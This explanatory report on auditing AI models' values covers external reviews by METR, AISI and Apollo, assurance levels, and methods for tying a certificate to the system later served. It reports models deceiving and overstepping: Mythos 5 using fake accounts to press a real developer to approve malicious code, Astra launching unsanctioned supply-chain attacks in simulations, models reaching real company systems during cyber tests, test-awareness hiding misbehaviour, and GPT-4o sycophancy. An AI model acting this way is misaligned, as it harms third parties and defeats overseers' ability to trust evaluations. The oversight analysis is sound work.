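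On a literal reading, the constitution doesn't cover Mythos 5.1, because Mythos isn't open to everyone. But it shares its weights with Fable, a general-access model, and Anthropic trained those weights towards the constitution. Mythos is therefore covered if "model" means the weights, but not if it means the configuration a customer buys. An auditor can reasonably hold Mythos to the constitution, except where its looser safeguards are meant to allow something different. A helpful-only version lacks the training that the constitution is supposed to guide, so it is no surprise if it fails to live up to the document.

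OpenAI's Model Spec has a wider scope, because it describes the intended behaviour of the models that power OpenAI's products, including the API. That wording appears to cover GPT-6 Cyber, even though access to it is restricted. It is less clear whether the spec covers the open-weight gpt-oss-120b when someone runs it on their own computers, because the model then powers someone else's product. Some systems on OpenAI's list of cards, such as a classifier for images of child abuse, don't hold conversations, so a document about how an assistant should behave is of little use in auditing them.

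Even models covered by the Spec must also follow other rules. For users who may be under 18, OpenAI applies the Spec's principles through separate safety policies that set stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content. An auditor who tested ChatGPT with a teenager's account and checked the answers only against the Spec could pass a reply that breaks those policies.

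## What outside auditors were given and what they certified

A company that writes the standard for its own model, runs the tests and chooses the headline figures can easily make its results look better than they are. Outside assessors can correct for this, but they often assess something other than a model. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times, and some of those reviews involved no new tests.

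### An argument as the audit object

In August 2026 Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked solely from the company's internal report, so they judged a written argument about models and the monitoring around them.

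The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Others are that monitoring and similar barriers would probably stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. The argument is mainly about Mythos 5 and a second model, called "Model 2" in the report, which customers could not look up by that name.

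Much simplified, the argument multiplies three probabilities:

$$R \approx m \times c \times s$$

Here $m$ is the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, $c$ the chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and $s$ the chance that the safeguards then fail to stop it. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' limited capabilities kept $c$ low. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training counted for less.

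This matters for anyone who wants to read the review as a certificate of values. Suppose $m$ is 50%, $s$ is 80% and $c$ is 1%. The risk is then 0.4%, even though the model has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a later model has the same values and safeguards but $c$ is 30%, the risk is 12%.

METR was much less satisfied about the values themselves. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. It had raised a related problem in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement then was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment results. For example, a model might misbehave in 5% of certain situations, but recognise nine tests in ten and behave well in those. The measured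 rate would then fall to 0.5%, and a tester who ran 200 scenarios would have a better than one in three chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Anthropic also lists this limitation in its August report, and concedes that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the safeguards too much.

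Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusions during the company's checks. Still, letting a company veto reviews is bad for readers, who can't count the ones it has blocked.

### Deeper access, fewer published reasons

METR's access to Anthropic has varied a lot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR had an unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and interviews with staff. For the March review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

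METR (2026) had much less to work with in June, before the launch of Mythos 5. It tested the model through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Anthropic supplied a small amount of extra information. The tasks weren't hard enough to show the limits of what Mythos 5 could do. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

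Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement on 15 October, in which a METR team would get "employee-like access" and METR would publish its results. Anthropic reasoned that it can't make all the relevant evidence public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, but that outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR had engaged the reviewers of the misalignment argument before this announcement, and they didn't have the new access.

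The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Because it assessed the company, it could not support a certificate for any single model.

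METR had deep access for the November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from what readers could see, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The October review had no redactions, but it was based on limited access.

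Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such opaque judgement because nobody can develop safety standards from reasons they can't inspect. She also thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that can be cleanly checked and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control.

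Her objection is strongest for loss of control and weaker for a claim like the one about Model M. An auditor can define equal willingness to answer questions about five parties, and can publish sample answers about tax policy without helping a rival build a better model. The auditor may need to keep some questions secret so that the developer can't train on them, but this withholds much less information than keeping secret how fast a company's research is moving.

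### A hacking test with the safeguards off

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually tests models directly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). Zero Energy imitates a company network whose security design had been reviewed, and AISI planted no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, a true success rate below about 78% would be unlikely to produce that result. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range.

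The set-up favored the models in some respects. Nobody was actively defending the network, and an error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which are on in public deployment, and it warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with them on.

Switching them off makes sense for a worst-case estimate. But a ChatGPT customer who asks for the same attack is using a different system, so the 12 out of 12 result doesn't measure how often that customer's request would succeed.

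The perfect score is also weak evidence about the models' values, because the test measured whether they could find and use a route into the network. A model that breaks into a test network when authorised testers want it to is doing what it was asked to do, so the score doesn't count against its character. To judge its character, a tester has to look at what the model does when nobody has asked for an attack.

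### Tests of what models do unasked

AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra in September and found that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack targets people by tampering with software they rely on.

That result can be right even though Astra got about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks. OpenAI replayed ordinary work, whereas the institute used simulations in which an attack was possible and tempting enough to occur. A model could well improve in ordinary work and get worse in such simulations. An auditor who had seen only the replay might have certified Astra as better behaved than its predecessors, and one who had seen only the simulations might have certified it as worse.

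During one of the institute's evaluations, another model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real developer outside the simulation to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they realised they were in a test. A certificate would depend on which explanation is right, because an improvement that comes from recognising tests may disappear in real use.

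Apollo Research had the same problem in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, which was inconclusive. It had three days with the model, far fewer than the 20 business days that the European code of practice suggests for most tests. But more time alone might not have helped, because the model so often suspected it was being tested.

Developers hold records that no outside tester could generate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which Anthropic found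 while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

Preparing for an outside review therefore turned up something that the company's own search had missed. But the evidence is hard to apply to a released product, because the fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and all the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships. The incidents are a reason to worry about the released models, but they can't be used to estimate how often those models would cause similar incidents.

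### Findings with a stated scope

None of these bodies has certified a model's values in the strict sense, which would mean stating that a named model is honest, fair or safe to trust. The table shows the closest each assessment comes to such a statement.

| Assessment | What the assessor had | Object | Verdict on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2026 | API and a little extra information | Mythos 5's ability on 38 software tasks | None |
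| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra | Near-final snapshot for three days, some raw reasoning | Astra's tendency to deceive | Evidence too weak either way |
| AISI, September 2026 | Simulations | Astra's unsanctioned attacks | Worse than earlier OpenAI models in this setting |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic's case that misalignment risk was low | Case can't confidently rule out misalignment |
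| METR, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic's case on automated research | None |
| AISI, December 2026 | Models with cyber safeguards off | Ability to break into a network | None |

A review can also cover more than one model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examines the February report, covers "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model", and so leaves out Claude Mythos Preview. METR found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion even for the models covered. Extending a result to less capable models makes sense for dangers that come from ability, but not for values.

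These assessments are only findings, but a finding that specifies what was examined and lists the gaps is more useful than a certificate that omits them. Buyers still have no simple way to compare findings, because a test through an API and a review with employee-like access can both end in the words "low risk".

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Auditors should get more evidence as the level rises and as the audit's scope widens. This evidence can include a model's internals, its training process, records of computing use and governance, and interviews with staff. The last column applies the scale to Model M as an illustration.

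| Level | What it involves | Status | What it might mean for Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on the company's information; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline | The auditor runs the 1,200 questions and accepts the company's word on which snapshot answered |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at company risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The auditor also reads deployment records and interviews the people who write the system prompt |
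| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible | The auditor checks those records independently |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | The auditor would catch a company that served a specially neutral version during the test |

On this scale, the October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument belongs near the bottom, because it relied on one document that the company wrote. The November work looks closer to AAL-2. This comparison concerns access and doesn't imply that METR's reasoning was better in November than in October.

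An audit's AAL describes the strength of its evidence, not how well the model did. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Model M favours the governing party. Marketing departments could easily confuse the two by advertising an "AAL-2 model".

The proposal warrants some caution because several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo, and stand to gain if demand for audits grows. It addresses part of this problem by recommending that auditors disclose their financial relationships, along with cooling-off periods between jobs at auditors and developers and a body to audit the auditors. It also recommends research into ways of paying for audits that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

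### Auditing the company instead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the organisation as well as its products. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which somebody tests one part in isolation and assumes the result holds for the whole. They say risk comes from how digital systems, computing hardware and a company's governance interact. A model can also do harm before any customer has access to it.

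METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. A certificate for a product on sale would not have covered those agents.

The organisation matters for ordinary values claims too. Whether Model M stays neutral depends partly on who can edit its system prompt and whether anybody tests the edit first. Suppose the developer changes the product 12 times a year, and each change has a 5% chance of introducing a lean toward one party. Without checks, the chance of at least one lean in a year is about 46%. If a test before each release catches 90% of leans, the chance falls to about 6%. An auditor who confirmed that the developer runs such a test would have learned something they could not learn from any set of answers collected in a single week. Auditors who examined release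 procedures might have anticipated a failure like xAI's "MechaHitler" episode.

Certifying that a company has a good release process doesn't answer a voter's question about whether Model M is neutral. A careful company can still ship a biased model, particularly if its own test measures the wrong thing. A company-wide finding also covers many models at once, and it is of little use to someone who downloads open weights and runs them under a different prompt, because the developer's procedures don't apply after the download.

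At the lower levels of the scale, auditors' conclusions are mainly about a particular system, which is what the buyer of a named model wants. At the higher levels, auditors deserve more confidence, but their conclusions are increasingly about the company. The sensible solution is to report separately how a named version of Model M answered the 1,200 questions and whether the company's records and procedures give grounds for believing that result. The second finding supports the first, but neither can replace the other.

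### What deeper access puts at risk

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes the dangers of providing it. The report draws on 39 experts, including people from the leading AI companies, and had Google's support. It covers only closed models and private evaluators, not regulators.

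The report lists seven kinds of security risk. An evaluator, or someone who has broken into the evaluator's computers, could steal the model, tamper with it, or learn enough to reconstruct its capabilities. Testing can produce ways around the safeguards. People can accidentally expose information or lose their login credentials, and they can still have access after the work ends. Any of these could lead to someone using the model as a weapon. The report rates the risks separately for six types of access, from sending queries to handling training data and computing infrastructure.

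Its remedies come from ordinary computer security. Evaluators should get only the access and data they need, for a limited time. Most of this would hardly hinder an auditor, but the time limit conflicts with Brundage and colleagues' recommendations. They call for continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour, because a conclusion can become misleading within days. A monitor that only sends queries could probably stay in place safely, but permanent access to a model's internals is harder to justify because a thief could try to exploit it at any time.

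The incidents of 2026 showed that a model being tested can also endanger the world outside the test. An auditor who tests a model with its safeguards off therefore has to be able to contain it. Anthropic's four cases all came from environments that the same evaluation partner had built. After its own incident, the UK institute changed the security of its evaluations, and in October it described the work that remained.

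The most useful kind of access for a values audit may be less dangerous than some other kinds. In the *AuditBench* experiments, controlling exactly what text reached the weights helped more than reading the model's activations. A developer could offer that control through a restricted interface, without handing over any files. This would still carry some risk, because an auditor who can write the first words of a model's reply can also get around its refusals more easily. But Model M's auditor would need this access for only a few weeks. The system prompts and deployment records, which would explain a difference between the app and the API, are worth far less to a thief than the weights.

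## Tying a certificate to what is served later

Even an auditor with employee-like access examines a model on particular days, and people rely on the certificate for months afterwards. Model M's certificate covers a test on 3 and 4 November 2026. A voter who reads it in December needs to know whether the system being served then is the one that passed.

### Bound and unbound claims

In ordinary software this is mostly a solved problem. A firmware audit can give the hash of the file it covers, and anyone can check a device against it. Ristea and Mavroudis want something similar for hosted AI, and they start by defining what a name does. A resolution is a mapping from names to systems:

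$$r: \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of identifiers, such as "model-m", and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible configurations of the served system. The symbol $\bot$ means that the identifier resolves to no configuration, as when a developer has retired a model. The resolution is stable for an identifier over a context $C$ if the identifier resolves to the same configuration throughout $C$. A context can be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination of these.

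A claim is bound if its identifier refers to a single configuration everywhere and at every time the claim will be used, and unbound otherwise. Model M's certificate may well be bound for callers of the developer's API on 3 and 4 November, but for someone using a reseller in December it is unbound unless there is evidence that nothing relevant has changed.

A claim can be true even if nothing ties it to what is served later. "Model M favours no party" asserts both that some configuration favoured no party when the auditor tested it and that users now get that configuration. The test supports the first assertion. If the second fails, nobody can tell whether the certificate applies to the answers they get, and a researcher who gets different results can't tell whether the auditor made a mistake or the system changed.

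Git, a program for tracking versions of code, has both fixed and movable names. It computes an identifier for each saved version from that version's contents, so the identifier can never refer to anything else. A branch name moves to newer versions by design. A tag is supposed to keep referring to the same version, but people can move it. A model alias works like a branch name, and a dated snapshot works like a tag, so the snapshot is only as reliable as the developer's promise not to change which model it refers to.

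Applying the definition takes some judgement, because a resolution fails only when the configurations are "materially different". A new filter for biology questions is material to a claim about pathogens but probably not to one about political parties. The auditor therefore has to list the components that could affect the certified property, or else every change of server would void the certificate.

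### The code that OpenAI returned

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a claim about a model could be tied to the system fingerprint, a configuration code returned by OpenAI's API, because it was the most detailed identifier available from any large provider. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests. They used a single American account, a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed, so any variation in the code had to come from OpenAI's side.

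Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. The most common code for a name accounted for only 7.2% to 18.8% of its replies. If $p_k$ is the share of replies with code $k$, the chance that two randomly chosen replies have the same code is

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k$$

so it is at most 18.8% even for the steadiest name, the GPT-4o snapshot of May 2024. An auditor who wrote down one code and checked again later would usually find a different one.

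The codes did carry some information about which snapshot was being served. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot. Two other GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name in the study. A full list of codes for each snapshot might therefore have helped auditors notice when an alias began pointing to a different one. But the study doesn't link changes in the code to changes in the replies, so it doesn't show how many of the changes were material. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

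### GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users is a clearer case, because the model's behaviour changed a lot under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

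Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" referred to the old model, then the new one, then the new one with a corrective prompt, and then the old model again. During the release and the rollback, two people could open ChatGPT at the same moment and get different versions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since launching the model in May 2024. It didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later promised to communicate about subtle changes too.

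Better identifiers would have let users see that something had changed, but they wouldn't have helped OpenAI recognise that the new version was bad, since it already knew which version it was releasing. Its offline tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The problem may also have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

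Model M's auditor could make the same mistake. A flattering model may agree with whatever party the user seems to support. If the user's politics aren't apparent in any of the 1,200 questions, the flattering version could pass the November test again in December. The auditor needs some questions in which the user reveals a political preference.

### What outsiders can check

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers on how much they disclose about changes after release, using 29 questions about matters such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. The mean score was 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI and Cohere scored highest, at about 62% and 63%, and Meta lowest, at 22%.

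| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Published safety figures | 7 of 9 |
| A documented name that always refers to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to trace an API reply to the evaluation of the version that wrote it | 0 of 9 |
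| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

No developer had a complete chain of custody. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", but the API offers dated snapshots and the card doesn't specify which one produced the results. Anthropic came closest. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and its API has a fixed name for that model. But some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, and customers can't check that the API runs the model it names.

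A developer could meet that last requirement only with technology that hardly any company offers to the public, so the zero reflects the state of the industry more than any one company's candour. But eight of the nine didn't name the tested snapshot, though doing so would have taken one line of text.

Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven hosting companies using four questions. They consider the strongest link they found to be Replicate's, which identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. A host can also keep offering a model after its developer stops. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

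The scores are based on public documents and ordinary API access, so a low score doesn't mean that a company keeps poor records internally. One person scored the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score, but didn't score the companies independently.

Another paper, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that none of seven developers and six hosts had a full chain of custody. It addresses the same question with a very similar method and also refers to "silent updates", so the two papers may well belong to one project, and it would be unsafe to count them as independent findings. The ICML paper adds four small experiments, in which behaviour varied with the host, the language, the type of response and the date. As in the two-route Gemini test in *the name is not the model*, outsiders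 couldn't trace the differences to a cause.

### How little one path can settle

The damage from a missing link depends on how many people use the untested paths. Let $s$ be the share of Model M's use that goes through the audited path, $p$ the rate of partisan answers there, and $q$ the unknown rate everywhere else. The overall rate is

$$F = sp + (1-s)q$$

Since $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1,

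$$sp \le F \le sp + (1-s)$$

If the audited API carries 30% of use and 2% of its answers favour a party, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 70.6%, because the other 70% of use is unaudited. The audit doesn't rule out the upper figure, though hardly anyone would believe it. Asking more questions through the API barely narrows the range. Even if the auditor proved that the API never favours a party, the range would still be 0% to 70%.

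Evidence about the other paths helps much more. Suppose a second product carries 50% of use and sends the same text to the same weights with the same settings, but its safeguards change one reply in 100. Its rate can then differ from the API's by at most one percentage point, so it is between 1% and 3%. The remaining 20% of use goes through resellers that nobody has tested. The overall range becomes

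$$0.006 + 0.005 = 1.1\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.006 + 0.015 + 0.2 = 22.1\%$$

Almost all the remaining doubt is about the resellers, so 100 answers from their traffic would reduce it more than another thousand from the API. If the auditor draws those 100 at random and none favours a party, the resellers' rate is below 3% with 95% confidence, and the upper end of the range falls to about 2.7%.

An unannounced update has the same effect as an untested path. If the developer replaces the API's weights halfway through the year people rely on the certificate, the audited share drops from 30% to 15% and the range widens to between 0.3% and 85.3%. These figures also assume that the auditor's questions resemble what people ask on each path.

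### When to test again

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for hosted models. A capability trigger requires the developer to repeat the full evaluation when a change shifts benchmark scores or refusals past a set threshold, or gives the model a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger requires the developer to update its documentation when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from their earlier pattern. A component trigger requires the developer to log a notice within a fixed time whenever it changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing.

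The proposed thresholds are only illustrations, and any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to optimise for the test prompts. Still, an agreed threshold would leave providers less discretion than the EU code, which refers to "material" changes.

For values, this proposal seems to put the weaker requirement on the more important changes. A line in Model M's system prompt that nudges voters towards the governing party might leave every benchmark score and refusal rate unchanged. The developer would then have to disclose the edit but not test its effect. A simpler rule for a values certificate could require rerunning the 1,200 questions after any change to a component that handles political questions.

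The comparison should be question by question, because a better total can hide new faults. Say the old version of Model M gave 24 partisan answers and the new version gives 20. If only five questions drew partisan answers from both versions, the update has fixed 19 faults and introduced 15. *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, builds a release check around such paired results. It uses a frozen set of safety questions and returns one of three decisions: release, block or escalate. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) assigns the testing to businesses that build on a model. They keep test suites for the risks of their own application, and a failed test triggers a review. This suits a newspaper whose chatbot runs on Model M, since it can run its own tests even if the developer doesn't announce an update.

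However thoroughly a model is tested before an update, it still needs testing afterward. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, with a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. All these schemes also depend on updates arriving one at a time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that keep learning while they serve users. Such a model would have no separate release to test, and its certificate might have to specify how far the model may drift before the certificate lapses.

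### Repeated probes

Triggers only work if somebody notices the change. An outside auditor can look for undisclosed changes by recording how the certified system answers a set of prompts, then repeating the prompts later and checking whether the answers have shifted by more than chance would explain.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* makes continuous monitoring affordable by requesting only one output token per request and tracking each token's average log probability (the logarithm of the chance the model gave it). This works only where the API reveals log probabilities. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares endpoints with stored records of 16 models from ten families. It covers services that have replaced a model completely and services that send only some requests to a substitute. For the second kind, it also estimates the substitute's share.

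A shift in the answers is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. *AgentProv* warns that a hidden system prompt can distort a model's answers so much that a text-based test may wrongly indicate that an honest provider swapped the model. This false positive could still be useful for Model M's certificate, because a hidden prompt matters as much as a swap.

Finding no shift is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on the probes. *Trust from afar* tested how many queries it takes to detect altered copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The number depended more on the choice of prompts than on the type of alteration. Every ordinary set of prompts missed one backdoor, but a single query designed to look for triggers detected it. Probes about arithmetic could likewise miss a new political lean, so Model M's monitor should include questions about political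 parties.

A dishonest provider can also recognise the probes, send them to the certified version, and serve everyone else a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using two sets of probes. Anyone can repeat the check with the public set. The private set changes over time, and the monitor sends it from varied accounts and locations so that it looks like normal traffic. If the public answers stay the same while the private ones shift, the provider may have adapted to the public test. This makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out.

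Monitors may also face a legal obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking or contain broader limits on competing uses that could plausibly cover it. They propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest.

### Comparison with a reference copy

For an open model, an auditor can also compare the service with a local copy of the certified weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem in which the auditor has two sets of replies and asks whether they come from the same distribution. One measure of the difference is

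$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the service, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the reference copy, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the two sources are identical, replies match across the sources as often as within them, and the result is zero apart from chance. To find out how large a result chance can produce, the auditor shuffles the two sets together many times and recalculates.

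Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested this and other methods against providers who try to avoid detection. They mixed replies from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with replies from compressed copies of the same models. When a fifth of the replies came from the compressed copy, the test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling a model from its compressed copy, although earlier researchers had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time.

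An auditor also can't just check that the replies are identical to the certified model's. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and gave the same 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two open models. No reply matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Log probabilities show smaller differences than text does, but many providers reveal few or none of them.

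These failures may matter less for values than for billing. A customer who pays for full precision and gets a compressed copy loses out even if the replies look the same, whereas a voter is affected only if the answers about parties change. The auditor could therefore run the comparison on political questions, where a difference would bear directly on the certificate. Matching answers would support the result for those questions, provided that the service hadn't recognised them as a test.

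### Signed records from secure hardware

The remaining methods identify the system itself and don't depend on its answers. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the owner of the computer can't look into. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing records. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can use that key to check what is running:

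1. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it.
2. The chip signs a report of these hashes. The report includes a fresh number chosen by the outsider, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
3. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
4. If everything matches, the outsider opens an encrypted connection that leads only to that enclave.

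To link a certificate to later answers, the auditor would record the hashes during the test, including one for the weights. The provider would then serve the public from enclaves with the same hashes and sign each reply with a key tied to those hashes. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the audit itself in an enclave, so that users can later verify that they are talking to the model that passed.

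Speed isn't the main obstacle. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on a single graphics chip with 64 simultaneous requests, the secure mode cut output by just under 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15%. Large models that run across many chips are harder to run this way, and providers have to choose to offer the service.

Google has tried part of this with a commercial model. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model inside an enclave, so that Google couldn't read the test questions and the testers couldn't copy the weights. The partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing.

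The pilot falls short of a full chain of custody in several ways, most of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the testers couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild parts of the operating system from source to confirm that the published hashes were right. Google's own services signed and verified the report, so the testers had to trust the company whose model they were testing. The design also shuts the enclave down after the test. The pilot could support a claim about what ran during the evaluation, but it couldn't show that the public Gemini service ran the same thing.

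Even a perfect version would rely on the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's secrets leaked or it colluded with the cloud company, the signatures would prove nothing.

### Proofs of computation

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. For each reply, it produces a proof that the reply is the correct output of the committed weights for a given input. The user's software checks the proof without seeing the weights. *Trust from afar* proposes this because no statistical test can, on its own, rule out a provider that switches models whenever an auditor is testing. If every reply must come with a proof, the user's software will detect a switch because the proof will be missing or invalid.

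The drawback is the extra computing, which Cai and colleagues describe as substantial for large models. For now, the method suits small models or occasional spot checks better than a chatbot with millions of users. A provider that provides proofs for only some of its replies could still switch models on the others, unless the user picks which replies to check after receiving them.

A proof also covers only what its statement includes. Suppose the developer proves that Model M's certified weights produced the reply from *some* input containing the voter's question. That proof is valid even if the input also contained a hidden system prompt telling Model M to praise the governing party. Secure hardware has the same gap if the app adds the prompt before the text enters the enclave and the signed report doesn't cover it. A proof of which weights ran is therefore enough to tie a certificate about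 the weights to the reply, but not a certificate about the app.

To close the gap, the developer would also have to commit to the prompt, the filters and the routing rules, and publish a new commitment after every edit. The prompt could stay secret, since an auditor could read it privately and confirm that it matches the commitment. But after an edit like Anthropic's new rules on voting advice, the political part of any certificate for the app would need a new test.
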